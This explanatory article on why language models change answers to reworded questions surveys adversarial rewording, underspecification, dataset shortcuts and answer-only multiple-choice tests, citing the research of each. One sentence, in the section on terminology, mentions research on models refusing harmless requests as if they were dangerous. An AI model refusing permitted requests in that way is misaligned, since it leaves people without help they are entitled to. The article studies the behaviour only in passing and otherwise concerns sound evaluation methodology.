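# Why language models give different answers to the same question reworded, and how to measure robustness beyond held-out accuracy

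## Held-out accuracy, meaning-preserving changes and what counts as brittle

A language model is brittle when rewording a question without changing its meaning changes the model's answer. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) document a case from reading comprehension, the task of answering questions about a given passage. They gave BiDAF, a neural network, a paragraph about the Rhine and asked, "How long is the Rhine?" It correctly answered 1,230 km. When they added a second question mark, the answer changed to "more than 1,050,000". That number is the population of Cologne, which appears in the paragraph's first sentence, as their conference slides show.

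Doubling the question mark also caused errors on questions other than the one about the Rhine. Ribeiro and colleagues used a program to search for rewriting rules of this kind. When they applied this one throughout a set of questions kept out of training, BiDAF got 202 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, about 3% of its correct answers. They counted BiDAF among the state-of-the-art models of the day. That standing was based on the usual test, which included the Rhine question with only one question mark, and BiDAF received full credit for its answer.

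### Held-out testing and its assumption

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. A large model can achieve much of that fit by memorising, so the fit alone is poor evidence about new examples. The standard remedy, which Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls "one simple trick", is to split the data. Researchers collect one body of examples, set part of it aside at random, train on the rest, and score the model on the part it has not seen. Held-out accuracy is the share of those unseen examples that the model f gets right. For n test examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y,

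Acc(f) = (1/n) Σ v(f(x), y),

where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Some tasks use a v that gives partial credit.

Held-out accuracy supports a conclusion about future examples only if the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the usual name for this assumption, IID, short for "independent and identically distributed". When it holds, held-out accuracy estimates how the model would do on unlimited further examples from that source. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) explain that the assumption matters because a model typically has no mechanism for separating a cause from a mere correlation. If the test comes from the same source as the training data, this hardly affects the score, because every correlation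 that helped in training will help again in the test.

Ribeiro and colleagues criticised held-out accuracy because researchers usually gather test data in the same way as training data, while a deployed model's users write very different sentences. This difference is called distribution shift. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023) points out that the field has no formal definition of which texts belong to a given distribution, so there is no agreed way to decide whether "How long is the Rhine??" belongs to the same distribution as the training questions. Random splits were nevertheless the usual test of generalisation in language processing for decades, according to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022).

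### The tasks and the models

Five tasks recur in the research on rewording. In sentiment classification, the model labels a text, often a film review, as positive or negative. In natural language inference, it reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In an example from *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020), "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping". "The man is sleeping" would contradict "the man is awake".

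Researchers have mostly tested reading comprehension with SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer is always a stretch of words in the paragraph (Jia and Liang, 2017, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*). The F1 score gives partial credit for words that the model's answer shares with the correct one. A later version, SQuAD2.0, adds questions that the paragraph does not answer, for which the correct response is to give no answer.

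Researchers use the other two tasks mainly to test newer models. In multiple-choice tests, the model gives the letter of the correct option. The best known, MMLU, has 14,042 college-level questions. Mathematics word problems present a calculation as a short story. For example, a baker fills four trays with twelve rolls each and sells thirty rolls. How many are left? The answer is eighteen. GSM8K is a common benchmark of this type.

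BiDAF was trained only for reading comprehension. In 2020 Linzen described a different approach, which had become standard. Developers first pretrained a network on a vast amount of text, for example by having it fill in blanks, and then fine-tuned it by training it further on a much smaller labelled set for one task. BERT, a 2018 network that appears in many robustness studies, is trained this way. With a general large language model, the user states the task in a prompt, and the same model classifies reviews, answers multiple-choice questions and solves word problems.

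Developers now train language models on enormous collections of web text. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt notes that an evaluator can neither know nor control what data a model has been trained on. That data may include the test questions, a problem known as contamination. Sculley and colleagues go further and call the IID assumption "broken beyond repair" for generative models. A benchmark score for a large language model is therefore a held-out score only in a loose sense. The prompt also has features that can vary without changing the question, such as the phrasing of the instruction or the layout of the options.

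Larger models with broader training still have this problem. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that typing errors alone lowered the MMLU score of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading models of late 2025, by roughly 2%.

### Oversensitivity and undersensitivity

A model is oversensitive when it changes its answer even though the question's meaning has not changed, as with the doubled question mark. It is undersensitive when it keeps its answer after a change in meaning that requires a different one.

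Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, give an example from BERT trained on SQuAD2.0. In the passage, the Spanish attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. When asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", the model answered San Mateo with 98% probability. Welbl and colleagues then replaced Fort Caroline with Robert Oppenheimer, which made the question unanswerable from the passage. The model still answered San Mateo, with 99% probability, even though its training data had included thousands of unanswerable questions.

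Large language models make mistakes of this sort too. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 LeetCode programming problems and swapped single words that decide what the program should do, such as "max" for "min". They then ran code from six models against the tests for the original problem. They counted a program that failed those tests as a sign that the model had responded to the edit. Only 54% failed; the rest still solved the old problem. This measure is rough because a program can also fail the old tests by being broken. The models could not solve about 8–15% of the problems even before any edit, so the share that correctly solved the new problem may well be lower than 54%. The measure also counts unfairly against a model if a swap leaves the required output unchanged, since a correct program would then pass the old tests. The effect of the function's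 name is more telling. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced a descriptive name with a neutral one, the median share of programs that still passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. The descriptive name had apparently led the models to a familiar solution, regardless of what the rest of the prompt asked for.

A test for one of these faults can miss the other. For example, a program that gave the same reply to every input would pass a test for oversensitivity, even though it would be useless.

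Terms vary between papers. Jia and Liang call undersensitivity "overstability". Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, use "oversensitivity" differently, to mean that a model refuses harmless requests as if they were dangerous.

### When two wordings mean the same

Both faults are defined by whether the meaning has changed, but researchers have not agreed on how to decide when it has. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) reported that no definition of a paraphrase had been universally accepted. The most demanding standard is strict synonymy. One way to state it is that each text must follow from the other, a definition that *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022) takes from research on inference.

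Much ordinary rewording doesn't preserve meaning exactly. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) gives the example of a school whose buses "seat 40 students each". Changing "seat" to "accommodate" keeps the meaning, but changing it to "cram in" adds a judgement about the buses. The paper still counts the second rewording as a paraphrase, but only an approximate one.

For testing a model, a weaker standard is usually enough: the correct answer must stay the same. "Cram in" doesn't change the answer to a question about how many students a bus holds. Romanou and colleagues use a version of this standard, counting an edit as meaning-preserving when it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. The second condition rules out edits such as deleting "1,230 km" from the paragraph about the Rhine, which doesn't change the river's length but leaves readers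 unable to learn it from the paragraph. For robustness, then, an edit preserves meaning if the correct answer stays the same and still follows from the text.

Whether an edit meets this standard depends on the task. Another rule in Ribeiro and colleagues' paper replaces "is" with "was" in film reviews. "Ray Charles is legendary" and "Ray Charles was legendary" differ in tense and so in meaning, but both are praise. A sentiment classifier labelled the first positive and the second negative, which was a mistake. The rule flipped 4% of that classifier's correct predictions. In a question about who is president, the same replacement could easily change the right answer.

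Approximate paraphrase can be too loose. Bhagat and Hovy's list of 25 kinds of rewording includes substituting a rough numerical equivalent, so that "Disneyland is 32 miles from here" may become "Disneyland is around 30 minutes from here". That is fine in conversation, but a word problem that depends on the distance would lose the number it needs. So a text that people would accept as a paraphrase still needs checking against the particular question before a changed answer counts as an error. The check must also ignore the model's response because, as *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, preserving meaning is a property of the edit and not of the model.

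Research on image recognition largely avoids this difficulty. A picture is a grid of numbers, and an experimenter can change each one too slightly for the eye to notice. Ribeiro and colleagues' slides include a well-known pair of photographs that look identical. A classifier labels the first a panda and the second, which has faint noise added, a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The change is so small that the second photograph clearly still shows a panda.

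Text has no such measure of how small a change is. Adding "not" to a sentence usually reverses its meaning, while adding a second question mark leaves it the same. But a sentence with "not" can also mean roughly the same as one without it, and Bhagat and Hovy pair "Pat ate" with "Pat did not starve". Counting the altered characters or words therefore doesn't show whether the meaning has changed, so a person or a program has to judge whether the correct answer is still the same. If that judgement is wrong, the test can record an error that the model did not make.

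Jia and Liang thought that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so they left the question and the original paragraph unchanged and added a sentence at the end. One paragraph names John Elway as the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. They added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean and a "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model's answer changed from Elway to Dean. The correct answer had not changed, so by the weaker standard this looks like oversensitivity. Jia and Liang diagnosed the opposite fault, because the model had failed to detect that the new sentence was about a different game. Both labels describe a model's behavior under a given comparison, so they can both apply to the same wrong answer.

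### One hundred questions in two wordings

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A tester rewords every question without changing any of the correct answers, and the model again gets 90 right. Going by accuracy, the rewording had no effect. But suppose also that the ten errors in the first round and the ten in the second fall on different questions:

| | Right in wording B | Wrong in wording B |
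|---|---|---|
| Right in wording A | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong in wording A | 10 | 0 |

Twenty answers have flipped, ten from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, so the average accuracy is unchanged. The model answers only 80 questions correctly both times. Strict accuracy is the share of questions, like these 80, that a model answers correctly in every wording tried.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often rewording a question changes whether a model answers it correctly. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in each of two wordings, and let k be the number it gets wrong in both. Then it gets 80 + k questions right both times, and 20 − 2k switch between right and wrong. The value of k can be anything from 0 to 10. If k is 10, the model gets the same ten questions wrong both times and none switch. If the errors in the two wordings were statistically independent, k would be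 about 1 and about 18 questions would switch.

Consistency is how often the answers to the two wordings agree, whether or not they are right. In the table it is 80%, the same as strict accuracy, but the two can differ. A model that gave the same ten wrong answers in both rounds would have a consistency of 100% and a strict accuracy of 90%.

It also matters which flips a study counts. Ribeiro and colleagues' 202 flips are all answers that went from right to wrong. Counted the same way, the table would have 10 flips. Their 3% does not mean that accuracy fell by three points, because doubling the question mark may also have corrected some wrong answers.

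Strict accuracy depends on how many wordings the tester tries. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in ten wordings and gets 90% right in each. If it never misses the same question twice, it misses every question once, and its strict accuracy is zero.

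## Why a high held-out score does not show what a model has learned

Two models can give the same answers on every held-out example and still follow different rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. A network could succeed by counting, accepting any string with as many closing as opening brackets. It could also succeed by checking the nesting, which requires equal numbers and also that no bracket closes before it has opened. The string `(())` passes both checks, and the string `)` fails both. Every string used for training and held-out testing either passed both checks or failed both, so the two rules always gave the same label.

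All the networks got at least 99% of the held-out strings right. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings such as ))((, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but in the wrong order. One group of networks accepted nearly all of these, as the counting rule requires, and another group rejected most of them. A small third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. That rule would have mislabelled half of the invalid held-out strings, so these networks cannot have used it there and used it only on unfamiliar strings.

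Networks trained on English grammar showed the same split. Li and colleagues trained 79 networks to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, but the training data included only sentences for which moving the first auxiliary gives the same result. The two rules differ on "the bird that can sing has left". The correct rule gives "has the bird that can sing left?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "can the bird that sing has left?" All 79 networks had perfect held-out accuracy, but on new sentences where the rules differ, some followed the correct rule and others moved the first auxiliary.

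### How far accuracy can fall on other inputs

Learning theory limits how much a model's error rate can rise when its inputs come from a different distribution. Let P be the distribution of held-out examples and Q some other distribution, such as reworded questions. For a fixed model f and a fixed rule for which answers are right, let E be the set of inputs that f gets wrong. The model's error rate is P(E) on the first distribution and Q(E) on the second.

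The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. Since E is one such set,

|Acc_P(f) − Acc_Q(f)| = |P(E) − Q(E)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) proved a looser version, with twice this distance and an extra term for cases where the right answers differ between the two sources. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (Siry, Webster and colleagues, 2020) showed that the factor of two is unnecessary.

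When P and Q are the same, the distance is 0, and a held-out score is good evidence of how the model will do on fresh examples. The limit loosens quickly as P and Q move apart. In an example from Siry and colleagues, two distributions share about 38% of their probability, so the distance is 0.62. A model that is wrong on 5% of P could be wrong on up to 67% of Q.

A held-out set and a reworded version of it can have almost no overlap. Suppose that one held-out question in 1,000 ends with two question marks, and that a tester rewords the whole set so that every question does. The total variation distance between the two sets is then at least 0.999, so a model with 90% held-out accuracy could score anything from 0% to 100% on the reworded set and stay within the limit. The distance is this large even though the sets look almost identical to a reader, because it depends only on how often each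 exact input occurs. A model that failed on every question with a doubled mark would lose about a tenth of a percentage point on the held-out test.

Ben-David and colleagues thought this distance too strict because it allows for errors on any set of inputs, including sets on which no realistic model would concentrate its mistakes. They replaced it with a narrower measure that considers only the inputs on which two models of a given type could disagree. Researchers can estimate this measure from unlabelled text. The new limit also includes the combined error of the best single model for both distributions, which must be small for the limit to be useful.

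The narrower measure may not help much for large neural networks. It is again close to its maximum if the type of model is flexible enough to include two networks that agree on ordinary questions but disagree on those with doubled marks. Siry and colleagues point out that deep networks can fit even random labels, and they doubt that classical measures of a model's flexibility will give realistic limits.

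### Underspecification

The brackets show that different solutions can exist. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue that training often does not reliably find the right one. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. Which model a developer gets may then depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values and the order of its training examples.

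D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which a model must learn the wrong rule to get the best possible held-out score. In one medical dataset, doctors had drawn in ink around skin lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis, so any model trained to do well on those photographs would learn to use it, and training again with a new seed would not help. Underspecified training produces models with different faults each time, so repeating the training is a way to detect it.

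McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, starting each run from the same pretrained copy. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 held-out examples. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

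McCoy and colleagues then tested the same models on HANS, a challenge set, which is a test set built to include cases that a suspected shortcut gets wrong. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but does not carry the meaning the task is about. Here the suspected shortcut was to assume that the second sentence follows from the first if all its words appear in the first. In each example below, the second sentence does not follow from the first.

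| Test examples | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held out | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The second row contains some of the simplest sentences in the set, yet accuracy on them ranged from 0% to 66% across runs. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best run did not reliably distinguish subject from object. Every run scored at least 93% on matching examples where the second sentence does follow, so the better runs did not improve merely by answering "does not follow" more often. All 100 runs failed on the passive sentences in the last row, so a new seed would not have helped there.

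The good and bad runs also seem to have found different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 models by whether a path of low training error connects their weights. These groups nearly matched the two formed by sorting the models by their scores on the word-overlap examples.

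D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained the network five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, which again gave 100 models. Held-out accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 84.4%. The rank correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on HANS was 0.07. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both tests, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated. Choosing the model with the best held-out score would therefore have been little better than choosing at random for finding one that did well on HANS.

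D'Amour and colleagues also ran the models on a 2018 test by Naik and colleagues, which adds spelling errors to inference examples. Held-out accuracy did partly predict performance there, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.43 on two versions of the test. All 100 models were within a point of each other in held-out accuracy, so these correlations don't show whether a model with 90% held-out accuracy is more robust than one with 70%.

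Score gaps of under a point can also be mostly luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 runs that fine-tuned the smaller BERT to recognise paraphrases. The error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, which would have fallen to an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test examples. The larger BERT's error rates had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, nearly all of which would have remained.

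Later work on pretraining suggests that scale makes models more alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. Late in training, larger models grew more similar again after a period of divergence, while smaller ones never did. Agreement was weaker on rare words and content words, such as nouns, than on frequent words and function words. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty pretraining runs, found that benchmark accuracy was generally consistent across models of the same size trained with different seeds, apart from a few outliers. But McCoy and colleagues' models were also consistent on their ordinary test, so stable benchmark scores cannot show whether two models would treat a reworded question alike.

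In *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad trained several models together to answer questions about pictures, penalising them for relying on the same features. Three of the models gave identical answers on most of the training and held-out data while using different parts of the picture. They conclude that developers cannot use held-out accuracy to identify which model will do best on different kinds of data unless they add some assumption about which features matter.

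### When single words predict the label

One such assumption could be that no single word should matter on its own. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) defend this assumption for tests of language understanding. "Amazing" usually appears in positive reviews, but a reviewer can also write it sarcastically or after "not", and a competent reader considers the context. Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if each single feature, such as the presence of a particular word, leaves every label equally likely. If the labels are positive and negative, half of all reviews containing "amazing" would have to be negative.

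Real collections are seldom so balanced, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to show what follows. Suppose that a person draws reviews from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative review, the person discards the review with probability r and draws another. Of the reviews with "amazing", the positive half all survive, while the negative half shrinks to (1 − r)/2. The share of positive reviews among the survivors is

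p = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0, the person discards no reviews and p is 0.5. With r = 0.5, the person discards half of the negative reviews containing "amazing", and p rises to 0.67. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't lower p. A random split leaves the same imbalance in the held-out part, so relying on "amazing" raises the held-out score too.

In Gardner and colleagues' model, discarding reviews represents all the habits and instructions that make people write or select some combinations more often than others. They don't suppose that people really build datasets this way.

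They also give a test for whether a word's imbalance is larger than chance would explain. If a word appears in n examples and a share p̂ of them have one of two labels, then

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n).

A slight imbalance is easier to detect in a larger dataset. Suppose that 55% of the examples containing a certain word are positive. With 100 such examples, z is 1.0, which could easily be chance. With 1,000, z is 3.2, which chance would rarely produce. A researcher who checks a whole vocabulary needs a stricter threshold, because a few words out of thousands will look unbalanced by luck. Gardner and colleagues checked 28,000 words and corrected for this, which put the threshold at a z of about 5. A word at 55% would need roughly 2,500 examples to reach it.

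In SNLI, another natural language inference dataset, a very large number of words passed the threshold, including common ones such as "for" and "to". To test whether models learn these imbalances, Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI a single word in place of one sentence and left the other sentence empty. Words strongly tied to a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with words that weren't. However, a single word is a very unusual input, and it may have less influence inside a full sentence.

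### Correlation and invariance

Gardner and colleagues treat all correlations between single words and labels as spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this puts very different words in the same category. For example, "pizza" and "amazing" might both tend to occur in positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does. One can also easily imagine a group of reviewers who dislike pizza, but not one that uses "amazing" as a criticism.

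Eisenstein makes the point exact with a small grammar. Each sentence names a food, pizza or sushi, and then praises or criticises it. The four combinations have these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0.5, three quarters of the sentences about pizza are positive, but swapping "sushi" for "pizza" in a sentence never changes its sentiment. A model that learned to associate pizza with positive sentiment would do well on held-out sentences from this grammar and badly on sentences from reviewers who favour sushi (a negative α).

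The grammar also has negation, so praise can be "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing", and criticism can be "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". If these four phrases are equally common, half of the sentences containing "wasn't" are positive, and so are half of those containing "delicious", so neither word correlates with the label. But adding or removing "wasn't" always reverses the sentiment, and so does replacing "delicious" with "disappointing". A word can therefore affect the label without predicting it by itself.

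Perfect balance of this kind is also very unlikely. If 90% of both the positive and the negative sentences contain no negation, then 90% of the sentences containing "delicious" are positive. This correlation reflects the word's meaning, not a bias that someone introduced. Eisenstein concludes that a word must correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but that correlation alone is not enough. A researcher has to know something about the task to tell a spurious word like "pizza" from a meaningful one like "delicious".

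They differ in counterfactual invariance, which *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines for models. Let Z be something that should not affect the answer, such as a film's genre when the task is to predict a reviewer's star rating. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z, with everything else unchanged. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, except in cases with zero probability. If changing "Adam Sandler" to "Hugh Grant" in a review changes the predicted rating, the model is not invariant to genre. When Z is the wording, a model that fails this condition has the oversensitivity that rewording tests are designed to detect.

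Researchers cannot confirm from ordinary data that a model is invariant, because each review exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived weaker conditions that can be checked. Which condition applies depends on how the data arose. A reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the text of the review, so the rating is a cause of the text. Among reviews with the same star rating, a model invariant to genre must then have the same distribution of predictions in every genre. Votes on whether a product review is helpful are instead an effect of the text. If some outside factor, such as the kind of product, links these votes to the review's sentiment, a model invariant to sentiment must have the same distribution of predictions for positive and negative reviews.

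A model can meet these conditions and still not be invariant. It might predict high ratings for 80% of comedies and 80% of romances, but change its prediction for many individual reviews when the actor's name changes. Similarly, a model can be equally accurate on two wordings of the same questions but get different individual questions right in each.

Invariance does offer a guarantee that held-out accuracy lacks. Veitch and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the invariant model with the lowest expected error on the training distribution is also the best invariant model on certain other distributions. Those distributions must have the same causes and effects and the same mix of labels as the training distribution, and may differ from it only in the non-causal link between Z and the label. In Eisenstein's grammar, this would cover a change in α. But someone has to choose Z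 first, and Veitch and colleagues say that whether a dependence counts as spurious is a judgement about the application.

### When a model ignores too much

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that developers cannot, in general, avoid that judgement by training a model to ignore every sufficiently small change to its input. Their experiments used images, but the argument applies to any measure of distance between inputs.

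A small change to an input can change its correct answer, while a much larger change can leave the answer the same. If distance is counted in words, "the film was not good" is one word away from "the film was good" and means the opposite, while "I thought this movie was excellent" is much further away and is still praise. Suppose a model is made to classify as praise every sentence within some distance of "the film was good". If that distance is too small to include "the film was not good", the model may still get the distant rewording wrong, which is oversensitivity. If the distance is large enough to include "the film was not good", the model must get that sentence wrong, which is undersensitivity.

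A measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed inputs with the same answer closer together than inputs with different answers. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a measure is as hard as solving the original task, because anyone who had it could classify a new input perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a published model that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The model had been mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy however an attacker altered the images, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used a program to alter 100 images within that limit, trying to turn each digit into a different one, and asked people what they saw. The model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people on only 63% of the images.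 On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, the model agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes within the limit never turn one digit into another.

Training for robustness had made the problem worse. When people read one of the program's images as a new digit, an ordinary network agreed with them 51% of the time, while the five models trained for robustness agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. The two goals are compatible, since a model that always gave the right answer would be neither oversensitive nor undersensitive. The problem comes from using distance as a substitute for meaning. A developer who trains on rewordings that people have checked avoids that substitution, at least for the rewordings in the set.

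Tramèr and colleagues searched for images that would make the models fail, and McCoy and colleagues used sentences designed so that a shortcut would give the wrong answer. Together with the theory, such results show that a model with a high held-out score can fail badly on other inputs and that the score may not reflect this, but they don't show that failures are common on the rewordings people actually use. Under the limit based on total variation distance, doubling a question mark could make nearly all of a model's correct answers wrong, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues found that it did so for about 3% of BiDAF's.

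## Shortcuts in datasets and the hand-written test sets that expose them

Many words predict a label in SNLI because of how people wrote the dataset. Its developers showed paid online workers the caption of a photograph, called the premise, and asked for three new sentences, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the caption, one possibly true, and one definitely false. For example, one caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock. The true hypothesis mentions "at least three people", the possible one says she is helping to provide for her family, and the false one says she is "not taking money" for her sticks.

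Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found habits in how workers wrote true, possible and false sentences. Workers often wrote true sentences by making a detail vaguer, such as changing a dog to an animal, and possible ones by adding a reason. For false ones, they often used a negative such as "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions may have taught them some of these habits. For a photograph of two dogs running through a field, the sample answers were that there are animals outdoors (true), that some puppies are running "to catch a stick" (possible), and that the pets are sitting on a couch (false).

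### Hiding the premise

If these habits reveal the label, a model should be able to predict it from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues trained and tested a simple text classifier on hypotheses without their premises. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for the majority-class baseline, which gives every example the most common label. On MNLI, which draws its premises from more varied sources, the classifier scored 53.9% against a baseline of 35.4%.

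Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran this test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network beat the majority-class baseline on six of them and scored 69.0% on SNLI. Its proportional gains over the baseline were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people had written hypotheses to fit a given label. But datasets built in other ways also contained clues. On one that a program had converted from another language task, the network scored 86.6% without the premise, while the best published model scored 80.6% with it.

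Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set in two. They called an example easy if their classifier had labelled it correctly without the premise, and hard otherwise. The best of three models that saw both the premise and the hypothesis scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. However, a model that used only the classifier's clues would get almost none of the hard examples right, so the best model must also have learned something else.

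A model that solves examples a hypothesis-only model gets wrong need not have learned to compare the two sentences' meanings. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave BERT the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. Accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so with the extra noun the model solved 15% of the examples that had been hard without it. One of these had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera". A person couldn't work out the label from that, but people in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras. The most similar training examples paired "camera" with a crying child and had the label "contradiction".

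A dataset can therefore pass a test that hides part of the input and still contain shortcuts. Feng and colleagues built an extreme case from SNLI by making three copies of every example, giving each copy a different label, and replacing the premise with the name of that label. A model that sees only the hypothesis gets the same sentence with three conflicting labels and cannot do better than chance, but a model that also sees the premise can read the label there.

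Testing for clues in the premise would expose that trick, so they also made a version with one code word added to each premise and one to each hypothesis. If the premise had code word A, then B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F contradiction and D neutral. Other code words in the premise changed what B, D and F meant. Neither sentence reveals the label by itself, but a model can get every example right by learning nine pairs of code words.

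*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a model's success without part of the input shows that the remaining part contains a clue to the answer, but not that models given the whole input use that clue. Researchers usually test for this using new examples in which the clue leads to the wrong answer.

### Multiple-choice tests without the question

The equivalent test for a large language model is to show it only the answer options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four models this way on three benchmarks: MMLU, the school science test ARC, and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. The models beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama 2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, which has four options per question. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and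 a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed the answers.

Training a model to find such differences raises the score further. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on answer options alone:

| Benchmark | Accuracy from the options alone | Chance |
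|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options instead of four. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, which seem to have made the right answer easier to pick out. Scores after fine-tuning measure how much the options reveal, not how models normally answer. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro's options.

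Replacing human writers with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could label inference examples written by language models without seeing the premise. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses contain similar patterns.

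More recent models also do well without the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested twelve, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. The researchers also read 180 of the explanations that three models wrote before answering, and found some shallow guesses. Given the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. The engine was correct because the hidden question asked which option could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

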